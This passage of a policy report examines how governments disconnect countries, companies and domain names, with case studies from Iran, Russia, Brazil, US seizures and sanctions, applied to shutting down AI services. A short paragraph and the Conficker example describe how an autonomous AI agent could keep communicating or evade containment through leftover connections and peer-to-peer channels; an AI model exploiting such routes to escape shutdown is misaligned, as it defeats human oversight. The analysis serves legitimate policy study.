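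When connections began to return in late January, most people could use only approved foreign services. These included Google's search engine, GitHub and ChatGPT, although OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Iran. Traffic was still only a quarter of its earlier level. Under a pilot scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, businesspeople could get international access if they proved their identity in person, registered fixed addresses and signed a pledge not to misuse it.

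Iran cut the connection again on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked. The shutdown lasted 2,093 hours, according to Dovhaniuk's *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions*. In late March and early April, scans from outside the country found 10,000 to 11,000 Iranian machines, about 1% of the usual number. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that the machines still reachable through the gateway mostly belonged to mobile networks' core systems, hosting companies and the state's own backbone.

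These scans can also mislead anyone judging whether a cutoff is working. After both restorations, the apparent number of Iranian machines rose to about 3.6 times its normal level, which might have suggested that Iran was better connected than before. Most of the extra machines did not exist, because equipment at the gateway was replying on behalf of unused addresses.

Dovhaniuk estimates the losses at more than $6 million a day, or over $520 million for the whole period. The full cost was probably higher, since this daily figure is a third of the estimate for Egypt in 2011, when far fewer people depended on the internet. The war makes any estimate uncertain, because businesses would have lost money even with a working connection.

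The effects on individuals are clearer. *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the cutoff affected about 90 million people and that some online creators lost all their income. Data in Tehran at times cost $7.50 a gigabyte, about a hundred times the normal price. On 27 May, the day after access began to return, traffic was only about 40% of its earlier level. A month later, *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reported that connections had become even slower and that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even with a VPN.

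Afghanistan's two-day shutdown cut off emergency communications for communities recovering from a major earthquake. According to Schneier on Security, it also grounded flights and interrupted banking. The Taliban government ordered the shutdown without giving a reason, although it had justified a local one two weeks earlier as a way "to prevent immoral activities".

Russia has built a system that can block individual services without disconnecting the country. Under a law passed in 2019, internet providers must install filtering equipment that the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls centrally. The equipment inspects traffic and can slow or block a service without the provider doing anything. When Roskomnadzor used it to slow Twitter in March 2021, the filter looked for "t.co", the address of Twitter's link shortener, anywhere in a site's name, so it also slowed unrelated sites,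 including reddit.com and microsoft.com.

The law also prepares for an emergency in which Russia would disconnect from the global internet and rely on its own network. GZERO Media thought this could provoke a public backlash, because Russians were used to fairly free access. In 2025 the authorities repeatedly shut off mobile internet across whole regions, citing Ukrainian drones, and began to exempt a list of approved domestic services from the outages. These exemptions make each shutdown less damaging for the government, so they may make shutdowns more common.

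### Getting around a shutdown

A VPN helps against a filter that blocks particular sites, but it needs a connection to a computer abroad, so most VPNs fail if the gateway discards nearly all traffic. Aceto and colleagues report that most such tools were useless in the first days of January's shutdown, and that more of them worked once Iran moved to its list of approved services. In June 2025, when Iran filtered traffic less completely, millions of people kept some access to the global internet.

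Satellite terminals bypass the national gateway. Iranians have used smuggled Starlink terminals despite a government ban, and people near a border can sometimes use a foreign SIM card. Both take money, preparation or luck, so neither replaces a national network. Most people are left without internet access, according to Schneier on Security.

An autonomous AI agent could need far less connectivity than a population does. During the longer shutdown of 2026, copies of an agent inside Iran could have kept communicating over the domestic network, and one on an exempted connection could have reached other countries. The Iranian government could accept these gaps because it wanted to stop millions of people from organising and sharing information. Containing an agent would mean closing every connection it could use, including those the government itself needed.

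### How hard a country is to disconnect

In 2012 James Cowie of Renesys, a company that monitored internet routing, rated countries by how many of their companies connected directly to foreign providers. This number is a rough guide to how many phone calls or legal orders a government would need to cut off the country. Cowie (2013), in *Internet Infrastructure*, checked the ratings against outages since January 2012 that had affected at least 90% of a country's networks.

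| Companies with foreign connections | Risk of disconnection | Countries in 2012 | Countries with a near-total outage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | Severe | 61 | 12 |
| 3 to 9 | Significant | 72 | 3 |
| 10 to 39 | Low | 58 | 2 |
| 40 or more | Resistant to disconnection | 32 | 0 |

The check supports the idea that countries with more providers are harder to disconnect, but it is weaker evidence about deliberate shutdowns because it includes accidents, such as cable cuts that affected Bangladesh. Many of the countries with 40 or more providers are also rich democracies whose governments had not tried to turn off the internet, so their record doesn't show that they couldn't.

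Such a rating can mislead, because the number of companies matters less if all of them obey or the state can bypass them. Renesys put Afghanistan in the low-risk group because its connections ran through several satellite companies and three neighbouring countries. Cowie wrote that the government in Kabul was "powerless to turn off the national Internet", but the Taliban did so in 2025. Russia was in the most resistant group, but its filtering equipment now sits inside providers' networks, so the regulator no longer has to persuade each company to act.

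For a newer measure, Qrator Labs models the routes from each country's networks to the largest international carriers, then removes one network at a time to see how many others lose contact with those carriers. It gives more weight to networks with more address space in the country. A country's score is the largest loss caused by removing any one network, so a lower score is better. The average score in 2024 was about 25%, and Brazil had the best, at just under 1%.

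On this measure, Qrator Labs ranked the United States 18th in 2023, up from 28th the year before. Renesys had also put it in the most resistant group. Both measures suggest that no single company's failure would disconnect the country. But a country's rank can change quickly. Japan fell from 16th to 45th in Qrator's 2024 ranking after one important network began to rely on a single provider. Qrator's measure also covers only one failure at a time, whereas a government could send orders to many companies on the same day.

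Even with clear legal authority, a president trying to disconnect the United States would have to deal with many companies, many undersea cables, land connections to Canada and Mexico, and satellites. The country has no equivalent of the gateway that carries nearly all of Iran's traffic. A rapid and complete disconnection therefore looks unlikely, although orders to the biggest carriers could badly reduce capacity.

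Cutting off most American households would be easier than closing the border, because three mobile companies and a fairly small number of cable and telephone companies serve most of them. Neither measure captures this, since both concern connections between networks and the wider world. But cutting off households would be a poor way to stop an AI system, because its data centres have separate connections. If only the border were closed, an American AI company could still serve customers throughout the United States.

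### Cutting off one company

A government can block all traffic at its border without knowing whose it is, but to cut off one company, it has to find that company's current IP addresses and block only those. The company may have data centres in several countries, and it can move to new addresses much faster than a country can build new cables.

Cutting off a company by routing is easiest when the company runs its own network and has its own addresses, as Facebook does. A government could make those addresses unreachable by ordering all the company's internet providers to cut it off. If those providers are abroad and ignore the order, the government can only block access for its own residents.

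Sharing a cloud company's addresses gives an AI company some protection, because blocking them also affects the cloud's other customers. SabaIdea, an Iranian video company, had five of its fifteen address blocks on a foreign content delivery network during the 2026 shutdown. Those five stayed reachable from outside Iran, while the others were subject to the shutdown. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka write that the Iranian gateway could not have cut them off without disrupting the delivery network for all its customers. They measured from abroad, so their results don't show whether Iranians could still watch the videos.

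In April 2018 Russia tried to block Telegram, a messaging app. Telegram moved much of its traffic to addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, and Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, blocked more than 15 million addresses despite the damage to the two companies' other customers. Unrelated shops and services stopped working, while most Russian users could still reach Telegram. Roskomnadzor lifted the ban two years later.

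Brazil had more success blocking X because the intermediary, Cloudflare, cooperated. In August 2024, a judge ordered the country's internet providers to block the social network. The following month, X began using Cloudflare, and many Brazilians could reach it again. The providers were reluctant to block Cloudflare's addresses because banks and government services also depended on them. Cloudflare then separated X's traffic from that of its other customers, which let the providers restore the block.

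Filters like Russia's and Iran's can sometimes block one customer at a shared address without that help, by reading the site's name, which browsers often send unencrypted when they open a secure connection. But a VPN hides the name, and browsers and websites increasingly support encrypting it. The cloud company can still identify the customer, since it has to know which customer each request is for in order to deliver it.

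## Removing a service from the domain name system

Removing a domain name avoids the damage caused by blocking a shared address, because each of a cloud company's customers has its own name. But any program that already has the address can still reach the service.

### Who controls a name

OpenAI has to register a .com name through a registrar, a company that sells names and sends the details to Verisign, the registry. Another company usually runs the name servers, which hold the current address. A government that wants to remove a name can therefore target the registrar, the registry or the company that runs the name servers.

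| Link | Who can act | Whose orders bind them | What users see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root zone | ICANN and Verisign | United States | Every name under the ending fails, worldwide |
| Registry | Verisign, for .com | The registry's home country | One name fails worldwide, or leads to a government notice |
| Registrar | The company that sold the name | The registrar's home country | The same |
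| Name servers | Often a company such as Cloudflare | That company's home country | The name fails worldwide until its owner moves it to other servers |
| Resolver | An internet provider, or a free service such as Google's | Countries where it operates | Only that resolver's users lose the name |

The registry is the most useful target because it can override the registrar. In February 2012, American prosecutors seized bodog.com, the address of an online gambling business. The owner had used a Canadian registrar, which an American court could not easily compel, so the prosecutors took their order to Verisign, the Virginia company that runs the .com registry, and the name stopped working in Canada as well as the United States.

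Courts can also give orders to the companies that run the free resolvers people use to get around their internet provider's blocks. In 2024 a Paris court told Google, Cloudflare and Cisco to stop resolving the domain names of a list of pirate sports sites. Cisco withdrew its resolver from France instead.

### The root zone after 2016

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, coordinates the root zone. Until October 2016 the US Commerce Department had to authorise each change to it. The department announced in March 2014 that it would give up this role, and ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2016) sets out the new arrangement. ICANN checks that a request really comes from the operator of the ending and meets technical standards. Verisign then edits, cryptographically signs and publishes the root zone. The agreement has an emergency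 procedure for restoring an ending that has broken down, but no procedure for removing one because a government objects.

According to the Internet Governance Project, most people in the discussions before the change wanted to keep Verisign's job separate so that ICANN would not become too powerful. CircleID's *Verisign and ICANN Renew Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* reports that the two have since extended the arrangement by eight years.

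The US government gave up its routine approval of root zone changes in 2016, but American courts still have jurisdiction over ICANN and Verisign, which are both American corporations. Verisign also needs ICANN's consent to move its root zone system to another country. In principle, a court or a new sanctions law could order them to delete a top-level domain.

American judges have been reluctant to seize a country's top-level domain. Victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran asked the courts to seize .ir, Iran's domain, from ICANN as Iranian property. In August 2016 the federal appeals court in Washington refused, because a seizure would harm too many people who had nothing to do with the debt.

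Twelve organisations run the root servers, which hand out copies of the root zone. IANA's *Root Name Servers*, the official list, shows 13 lettered identities because Verisign runs two. Each letter stands for many machines, and Make Tech Easier counted 2,003 worldwide on 11 August 2026. WhoisFreaks' *DNS Root Servers* lists nine of the twelve operators as American, including NASA, the Defense Department and an Army laboratory. The other three are Netnod in Sweden, RIPE NCC in the Netherlands and the WIDE Project in Japan.

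Control of the root depends mostly on ICANN and Verisign, and less on the American majority among the twelve operators. If the nine American operators deleted an ending from their own copies, resolvers could still query the other three, and resolvers that check Verisign's signature would reject the altered copies. The operators also say in their *FAQ* that requests to block an ending "may be politely declined or ignored". But if Verisign published a signed root zone without the ending, all twelve would normally distribute it within hours.

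*Control is Dead Long Live Control* (2022), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, says that nobody clearly oversees the hidden server from which Verisign distributes the root zone. This criticism is partly fair. The 2016 agreement requires Verisign to publish to such a server, but it is a contract between two American organisations, so it is unlikely to reassure Russia.

### Ukraine's request to remove .ru

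On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister asked ICANN to revoke the .ru, .рф and .su domains, permanently or temporarily (Fedorov, 2022). He also asked it to help revoke the security certificates of sites under those domains and to shut down root servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg. Ukraine separately asked RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, to withdraw Russia's addresses.

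ICANN's president, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request two days later. Marby (2022) expressed sympathy for Ukraine but said ICANN was an independent technical organisation with no authority to impose sanctions and no mission to punish anyone (Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off from the domain space*). ICANN's work on national domain endings mostly consists of validating requests from authorised people in the country concerned, and its policies do not let it disconnect an ending on its own initiative, according to internetnews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022). Marby also warned of "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system (quoted by IP Twins).

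The third request was different because the addresses in Fedorov's letter belong to ICANN's own root server, so ICANN could have switched off those machines without anyone's permission. Doing so would have achieved almost nothing, since Russian resolvers could have used other operators' root servers with a slight delay.

Revoking .ru might not have achieved much either. CircleID's *How Not to Take Russia Off the Internet* (2022) estimates that somebody could take about 15 minutes to set up a resolver that restored .ru, and that users would need another 15 to switch to it. Most people never change their DNS settings, so this understates the disruption to casual users abroad. But a large resolver operator could have restored .ru for all its users at once. Russia had also prepared its own copy of the DNS, so Russians would probably have noticed the least disruption.

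The digital rights group ARTICLE 19 condemned the invasion but supported ICANN's refusal in *Human rights law calls for an open internet*. The strongest practical reason for refusing is that the root zone works because nearly everyone chooses to use the same one. If ICANN removed domain endings during wars, China and other countries would have good reason to switch to their own version. They could do so fairly easily, since a mostly European group ran independent root servers until 2019 to reduce dependence on the United States. After a split, ICANN could no longer remove anything from those countries' networks.

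### Three chatbots and an American judge

Suppose a federal judge in Virginia decides that three chatbots are unlawful and wants to remove their domain names. The chatbots are ChatGPT (chatgpt.com), Claude (claude.ai), and the Chinese company Zhipu's ChatGLM (chatglm.cn).

Removing chatgpt.com is easy. The judge orders Verisign to remove it, and the name stops working in every country. But the order has to include every name the service uses. Netify's *ChatGPT Application* lists chat.openai.com as another main address, and Verisign cannot remove that address without removing all of openai.com, which would also disable OpenAI's email and its programming interface for businesses.

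An American court's power over the .ai registry depends on a contract. The .ai ending belongs to Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean, and a judge in Virginia has no authority over its government. But since 2025 an American company, Identity Digital, has run the registry's computers for Anguilla, and the judge could order the company to remove claude.ai. Anguilla might object that an American court was interfering with its property, and it could hire an operator in another country to prevent this from happening again. The judge would do better to order Anthropic, which is American, to give up the name.

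The judge can't remove the third name, chatglm.cn, because the China Internet Network Information Center in Beijing runs .cn and would ignore the order. The judge could order American internet providers and resolver operators not to resolve the name, but this would affect only their users. Deleting .cn from the root would affect more users, but it would also take down roughly 20 million other names.

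Whether a court can remove a domain name depends more on the name's ending than on the company's nationality. DeepSeek is Chinese, but its chatbot is at deepseek.com, so an American court could order the American registry that runs .com to remove the name worldwide. The Italian regulator that tried to ban DeepSeek had no such power. DeepSeek could move to a .cn name the same day, however, and the American court has no authority over the Chinese registry that runs .cn.

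### How long a removed name keeps working

Every DNS record has a limit on how long a resolver may reuse its copy. Wirewiki's *anthropic.com A records from 2026-05-27 to 2026-06-28* (2026) shows a limit of 300 seconds on the address of anthropic.com. That limit does not by itself mean that the name would stop working five minutes after Verisign removed it.

Access to a removed service could last much longer, because a resolver also keeps a record of which name servers to ask. In Wirewiki's *example.com NS records on 2026-05-27* (2026), that record had 85,417 seconds, or almost 24 hours, left before it expired. In Verisign's own copy of such records, the limit is two days.

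Suppose Verisign removes a .com name with these limits at noon on Monday. A resolver that has stored neither the name's address nor its list of name servers immediately fails to find the site. One that stored both, and saved the address at 11:58, uses that address until 12:03. It then asks the name servers again, because its record of them is still valid, and they return an address it can use for another five minutes. This can continue until 11:43 on Tuesday in the case Wirewiki measured, or until noon on Wednesday at the latest if the resolver follows Verisign's limit.

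The judge can shorten this delay by also ordering the company that runs the name servers to stop answering. Every stored address would then expire by 12:05 on Monday. The operators of large resolvers can delete their copies sooner. Removing a whole domain ending takes longer, because resolvers may keep the root's records for up to two days.

Stored records also delay restoring a service. When a resolver looks up a missing name, it stores the answer that the name doesn't exist. Wirewiki's *ai DNS records* lists a one-hour limit on storing that answer for .ai names. If a court reversed its order, some users would have to wait up to another hour to reach the service.

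### Stored addresses and new names

An app can connect directly to a service's IP address without looking up its name. Netify's *Hostname Info* lists about two addresses for api.claude.ai, on Anthropic's own network. A developer could build such addresses into its app so that it kept working after the name was removed. But internet providers could easily block them, because they are few, fixed and on the company's own network.

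A service removed from the domain name system would later have trouble renewing its security certificate. A certificate proves to a browser or app that it has reached the real owner of a name, and the owner must show control of the name to renew it. Since March 2026, new public certificates have lasted at most 200 days. An app's developer can avoid this problem by making the app trust the company's own certificate, but a website can't change which certificates its visitors' browsers trust.

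A service that loses its domain name can simply register a new one, which costs about $10 and takes minutes, and point it to the same computers. Users of a website would have to find out the new name, but an app can contain a list of spare names and try each in turn. Business customers would have to change a line in their software, though their lawyers might not allow it.

### American domain seizures

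US agencies have seized thousands of domain names since 2010, mostly from sites selling counterfeit goods or offering pirated films and sport. They usually obtain a warrant and have the registry redirect the name to a page with government seals. Several cases show that this does little to disrupt a service that keeps its computers.

In early 2011 the US government seized the .com and .org names of Rojadirecta, a Spanish site that linked to sports broadcasts, although Spanish courts had found the site lawful. The site stayed online under other domain endings, including Spain's .es. The government dropped the case and returned the names 19 months later. In June 2021 the Justice Department seized 33 names used by Iranian state media, including presstv.com. Press TV was back within hours at a .ir address, which no American registry controls.

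Seizures can also affect the wrong people. In February 2011, agents pursuing child abuse images seized mooo.com, a domain shared by users of a free service. For several days, visitors to about 84,000 unrelated sites saw a notice about child pornography. Seizing an AI company's domain could cause the same problem if the company gives each business customer an address under it.

In the most successful case, the United States seized Megaupload's servers as well as its domain names in January 2012, and police in New Zealand arrested its founder. The site had held more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study which found that film studios' digital revenue rose by 6.5% to 8.5% after the shutdown. By contrast, when German police closed Kino.to, which only linked to pirated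 films on other sites, new linking sites replaced it and legal viewing did not increase.

### Blocking one site and blocking many

Britain used a weaker measure than seizure. Courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, not to resolve the names of pirate sites. The sites kept running, and people in other countries could still use them. Danaher and colleagues compared three rounds of blocking, which covered The Pirate Bay in May 2012, 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014.

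The study used records from a company that pays people to let it track their browsing. Everyone faced the same blocks, so the study compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had hardly used them. If heavy users changed their habits more after a block, the block was the likely cause.

| Block | Visits to blocked sites | Other pirate sites | Paid streaming sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
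| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Fell by 80% to 95% | More visits | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Fell by 80% to 90% | Fewer visits to file-hosting sites | More visits |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Fell by 88% | Fewer visits | More visits |

An earlier analysis of the 2014 block by Danaher, Smith and Telang (2016) put the fall in visits at 90%.

In 2012, the heaviest users cut their monthly visits to The Pirate Bay from 231 to 12, while visits to similar sites rose from 80 to 103. They also visited VPN providers' sites more often. In the two later rounds of blocking, the people affected used paid streaming sites 7% to 12% more. In 2014, someone who had visited the blocked sites ten times a month used paid services roughly 11% more than a similar person who had never visited them.

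Danaher and colleagues think the result depended on how many sites were blocked. A Pirate Bay user probably knew another pirate site. With dozens blocked, it took effort to find one that worked and wasn't full of malware, and a subscription began to seem easier.

This is plausible, but three rounds of blocking are few to generalise from, and other things changed between them. Netflix opened in Britain only in January 2012, so people blocked from pirate sites had better legal choices in 2014 than in 2012. The records for the first two rounds cover only ten groups of people, not individuals. In 2014 heavy users' visits to other pirate sites were already falling slightly before the block, and the study makes no claim about the exact size of that effect. Smith and Telang's research centre has also received money from the American film industry, which wanted evidence that blocking works. The firmest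 result is the large fall in visits to the blocked sites, which occurred in all three rounds.

### What carries over to AI services

If American internet providers refused to resolve a foreign chatbot's domain name, most of its ordinary American users would probably stop using it, at least until they heard about a new one.

The evidence on substitution also applies to AI, and matters more there than for films. People who lose one chatbot already know several others, so blocking one would mostly send its users to its rivals. That is acceptable if the government objects to one badly secured model. If it objects to something every leading model can do, such as finding software vulnerabilities, it has to block them all together, as Britain did with pirate sites. For an open-weight model, it would also have to block every company that hosts a copy.

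A closed frontier model is harder to copy than a pirate site, which helps the government. In 2012 somebody compressed all of The Pirate Bay's links into a file of about 90 megabytes, so anyone could put up a copy. Nobody can copy a closed model without stealing its weights, and a thief would still need a data centre to serve many customers. Blocked users would therefore find few replacements offering the same model, and most of those would depend on the original developer's computers. This makes those computers a better target than the domain name, for the same reason that closing Megaupload achieved more than closing Kino.to.

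Paying customers also make a company easier to track. It can't tell millions of subscribers its new domain name without officials hearing about it, and officials can add it to the list the next day. A pirate site has the same problem, but it has no business customers who would rather change suppliers than update their software every week.

Determined users would still get round such a block, as scientists in China did, and an autonomous agent could be even harder to stop. In early 2009 the creators of Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of computers, released a version that generated 50,000 possible domain names a day across more than 100 endings. Each infected machine tried 500 of them, looking for instructions. ICANN and registries around the world worked together to keep the worm's creators from obtaining the names. But machines infected with the new version could also pass updates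 directly to each other, without looking up a domain name.

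## What dependence on American infrastructure makes possible

Taking away a service's domain name or its routes leaves its computers running. The company that rents out those computers can shut them down, and the largest such companies are American. So are the main app stores, card networks and designers of AI chips. If a foreign AI company depends on these suppliers and ignores direct orders from the US government, the government could hurt it by giving orders to the suppliers.

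### How much of each layer is American

| Layer | Main American suppliers | Chinese substitutes | What a European company could turn to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud hosting | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent | OVHcloud, Scaleway, Deutsche Telekom |
| Content delivery | Cloudflare, Akamai, Amazon | Alibaba, Tencent, Wangsu | Smaller European networks |
| App stores | Apple, Google | Huawei, Xiaomi, Tencent | A website, or a smaller Android store |
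| Payments | Visa, Mastercard, PayPal | UnionPay, Alipay, WeChat Pay | Bank transfers and national card schemes |
| Satellite links | Starlink | Guowang and Qianfan, both unfinished | Eutelsat OneWeb |
| AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Huawei, Cambricon | Almost nothing at the necessary scale |

The best figures are for cloud hosting. Businesses spent $143 billion on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, of which Amazon took 28%, Microsoft 20% and Google 15%, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. CRN gives their combined share as 67%, but the three figures add up to 63%. The total was also 63% in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) by Synergy Research Group, the source of CRN's data.

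Europe depends on American infrastructure more than the world as a whole does. The same three companies have 70% of the European cloud market and local providers have 15%, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). The two largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each. European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold. The American companies run more than 140 very large data centres in Europe, according to Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market*. A European government could seize those buildings in a crisis, but it would still need the software and the people who know how to run it.

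International card schemes handled two-thirds of card transactions in the euro area in the first half of 2024, according to a European Central Bank figure cited in Agence Europe's *ICC judge Nicolas Guillou warns of Europe's banking and digital sovereignty*. A chatbot company cut off from Visa and Mastercard would lose many individual subscribers, but its business customers could pay by bank transfer.

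Apple and Google control the software on nearly all smartphones outside China, and Congress has already used that control to restrict a foreign-owned app. A law of April 2024 forbade American companies to distribute or host TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, with fines of up to $5,000 for each user. TikTok shut down in the United States for less than a day in January 2025, and came back after Trump promised not to enforce the law. Apple and Google still kept the app out of their stores until 13 February. They had little to gain from defying the law, and the possible fines ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. They would probably obey a similar law aimed at a foreign chatbot.

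Satellite links matter much less here because data centres use fibre. Starlink has far more satellites than any rival, but cutting off its service would mainly affect an AI company's customers in remote places or in countries whose governments had shut down the ordinary network.

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips. It designs them in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with machines from the Dutch company ASML, so the American government needs its allies' help to control the supply. Unlike the other layers, chips pass into the buyer's possession, so Nvidia ordinarily cannot shut off a chip it has sold the way Amazon can shut off a server it rents out.

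### Two accidental tests

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services in many countries. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the fault to the automated programs that update the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service. Other computers use these records to find it. One program was running very late and replaced a new set of records with an old one. Another program then deleted the old set as out of date, which left DynamoDB's regional service with no address. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers had to fix it manually.

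They restored the records in under three hours, but the disruption lasted fourteen and a half. Amazon's system for starting new virtual machines (the rented computers that customers use) depended on DynamoDB, and it failed under the backlog when the database came back. Some customers in other regions couldn't sign in because their logins relied on the Virginia region.

An Amazon cloud outage disrupted Snapchat, Roblox, Coinbase, Signal and Amazon's own Ring doorbells, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). The chief executive of Perplexity, an AI search company, blamed Amazon for the company's outage that day. In Britain, people reported trouble with the tax authority and with Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland (STV News' *Amazon web services return after global outage*). Those reports came from users, so they don't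 establish how badly each organisation was affected.

Machines already running in Virginia kept running, so an AI training run on them could have continued for all fourteen hours, as long as it didn't need the database or any new machines. A government that wants to stop training therefore has to make the cloud company shut down the customer's running machines. Amazon can do that, but the accident didn't test it.

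During the Cloudflare failure of 18 November, which took ChatGPT offline, Cloudflare's network at first kept recovering and failing again. Every five minutes, its system made a new copy of the file that caused the failure, and only some copies were too big. Cloudflare initially suspected an attack. X, Dropbox, Coinbase and the Moody's credit ratings service also had outages, according to *Cloudflare outage impacts thousands, disrupts transit systems, ChatGPT, X and more* (Chapman, 2025).

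A website can normally leave Cloudflare by changing its settings so that visitors connect directly to its own servers. But during a Cloudflare outage, most customers couldn't log in to do this, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had also failed. A company that suddenly lost its account could face the same problem, unless it had kept control of its domain name through another provider.

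Both outages show how quickly a popular service can go offline when it loses one supplier. They are weak evidence of how long it would stay offline, because customers knew that Amazon and Cloudflare were repairing the faults and mostly waited. The outages also caused more collateral damage than a deliberate suspension need cause, since a supplier can suspend one customer without affecting the others.

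Amazon did that in January 2021, when it stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, after the attack on the US Capitol. Apple and Google removed Parler's app at about the same time. Parler was offline for five weeks and then returned with a smaller host. A frontier AI company would find it harder to come back, because it would need tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few hosts have that many to spare.

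### Russia after 2022

Sanctions are a better test of deliberate suspension, because the target knows the supplier may never return. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Apple stopped selling its devices in Russia, Microsoft stopped new sales there, and Amazon stopped accepting new cloud customers from the country. Many existing customers kept the products and services they already had. Microsoft began withdrawing cloud products from Russian companies only in March 2024, after the EU banned the supply of some business software.

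Two large American carriers, Cogent and Lumen, disconnected their Russian customers, whose traffic moved to other carriers. Cloudflare kept operating in Russia, arguing that Russians needed more internet access, not less.

Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, and cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad. They still worked inside Russia, because the government had moved domestic payments to a Russian processing system after sanctions in 2014. Apple removed the app of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, from its store. Sberbank then repeatedly published new apps under other names, which Apple removed when it found them. The government legalised imports of Western goods without the manufacturer's consent, so phones and servers kept arriving through third countries, at higher prices.

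The Russian economy therefore kept its basic digital services, though their quality often fell. Russia never faced a sudden and complete cutoff, so its experience doesn't show that one would fail. It had eight years of warning, and most Western companies left gradually. But an AI developer that expects sanctions can also prepare.

### An email account in The Hague

In February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

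Microsoft disputes part of this. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court (heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan's account. The company later told a committee of British MPs that responding to the sanctions had been the court's decision. It then apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked for a correction, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

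Nobody seriously disputes that Khan lost the account, but there is disagreement about who made the decision. Microsoft has a strong commercial reason to say the court made it, because European governments are among its customers. If the court chose to give up one account to keep the rest, it did so because American law left Microsoft little room to serve Khan. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

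The sanctions on the court's judges affected much more than email. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, lost access to Amazon and Airbnb, and his bank cancelled his Visa card, according to JusticeInfo's *ICC judge urges EU to block US sanctions*. Guillou said the worst losses were services with no European alternative. Some European banks also close sanctioned people's accounts because they fear for their American business, even though the sanctions don't bind them directly (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Suppliers could similarly follow an American order against a foreign AI company, even in countries that disagreed with the order.

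### A refinery in India

In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian company part-owned by the Russian oil producer Rosneft. The EU had sanctioned Nayara on 18 July, but the United States had not. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global.

Nayara's staff lost Outlook and Teams, and the company said it couldn't reach its own data. It argued that Microsoft had based the suspension on a unilateral reading of the EU's rules, and that neither Indian nor American law required it. Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*). It also sued Microsoft in Delhi. By 30 July Microsoft had restored its services and told reporters that it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU (Hydrocarbon Processing's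 *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025)). Nayara then withdrew its case (Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*).

The case suggests that Washington is not the only government that can influence these suppliers. Microsoft does business in Europe and India as well as in the United States, so all three can put pressure on it. It cut off an Indian refinery because of European sanctions, then restored service within days of an Indian lawsuit. The lawsuit may not have been the reason, since Microsoft was also talking to the EU.

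Nayara could replace its email in days, but not the years of records held on another company's computers. An AI company that keeps its only copy of a model on a rented cloud has the same weakness. It can protect itself cheaply by copying the weights to an ordinary drive, but it would still need a data centre to serve its customers.

### How allies reacted to the June shutdown

When the US order of June 2026 took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline everywhere, many European politicians concluded that relying on foreign technology was risky. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a country which depends on others for its technology can be disconnected overnight, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model, though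 it had been out for only three days. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, said he wanted Fable 5 back. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the episode a warning about relying too heavily on certain models, according to Shivaram, in *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation*.

According to Politico, as cited in 24 Chasa's *Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, the US restrictions on Anthropic were the first time Washington had cut off Europeans' access to frontier American technology. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". The Commission had published its plans for technological sovereignty only a week earlier.

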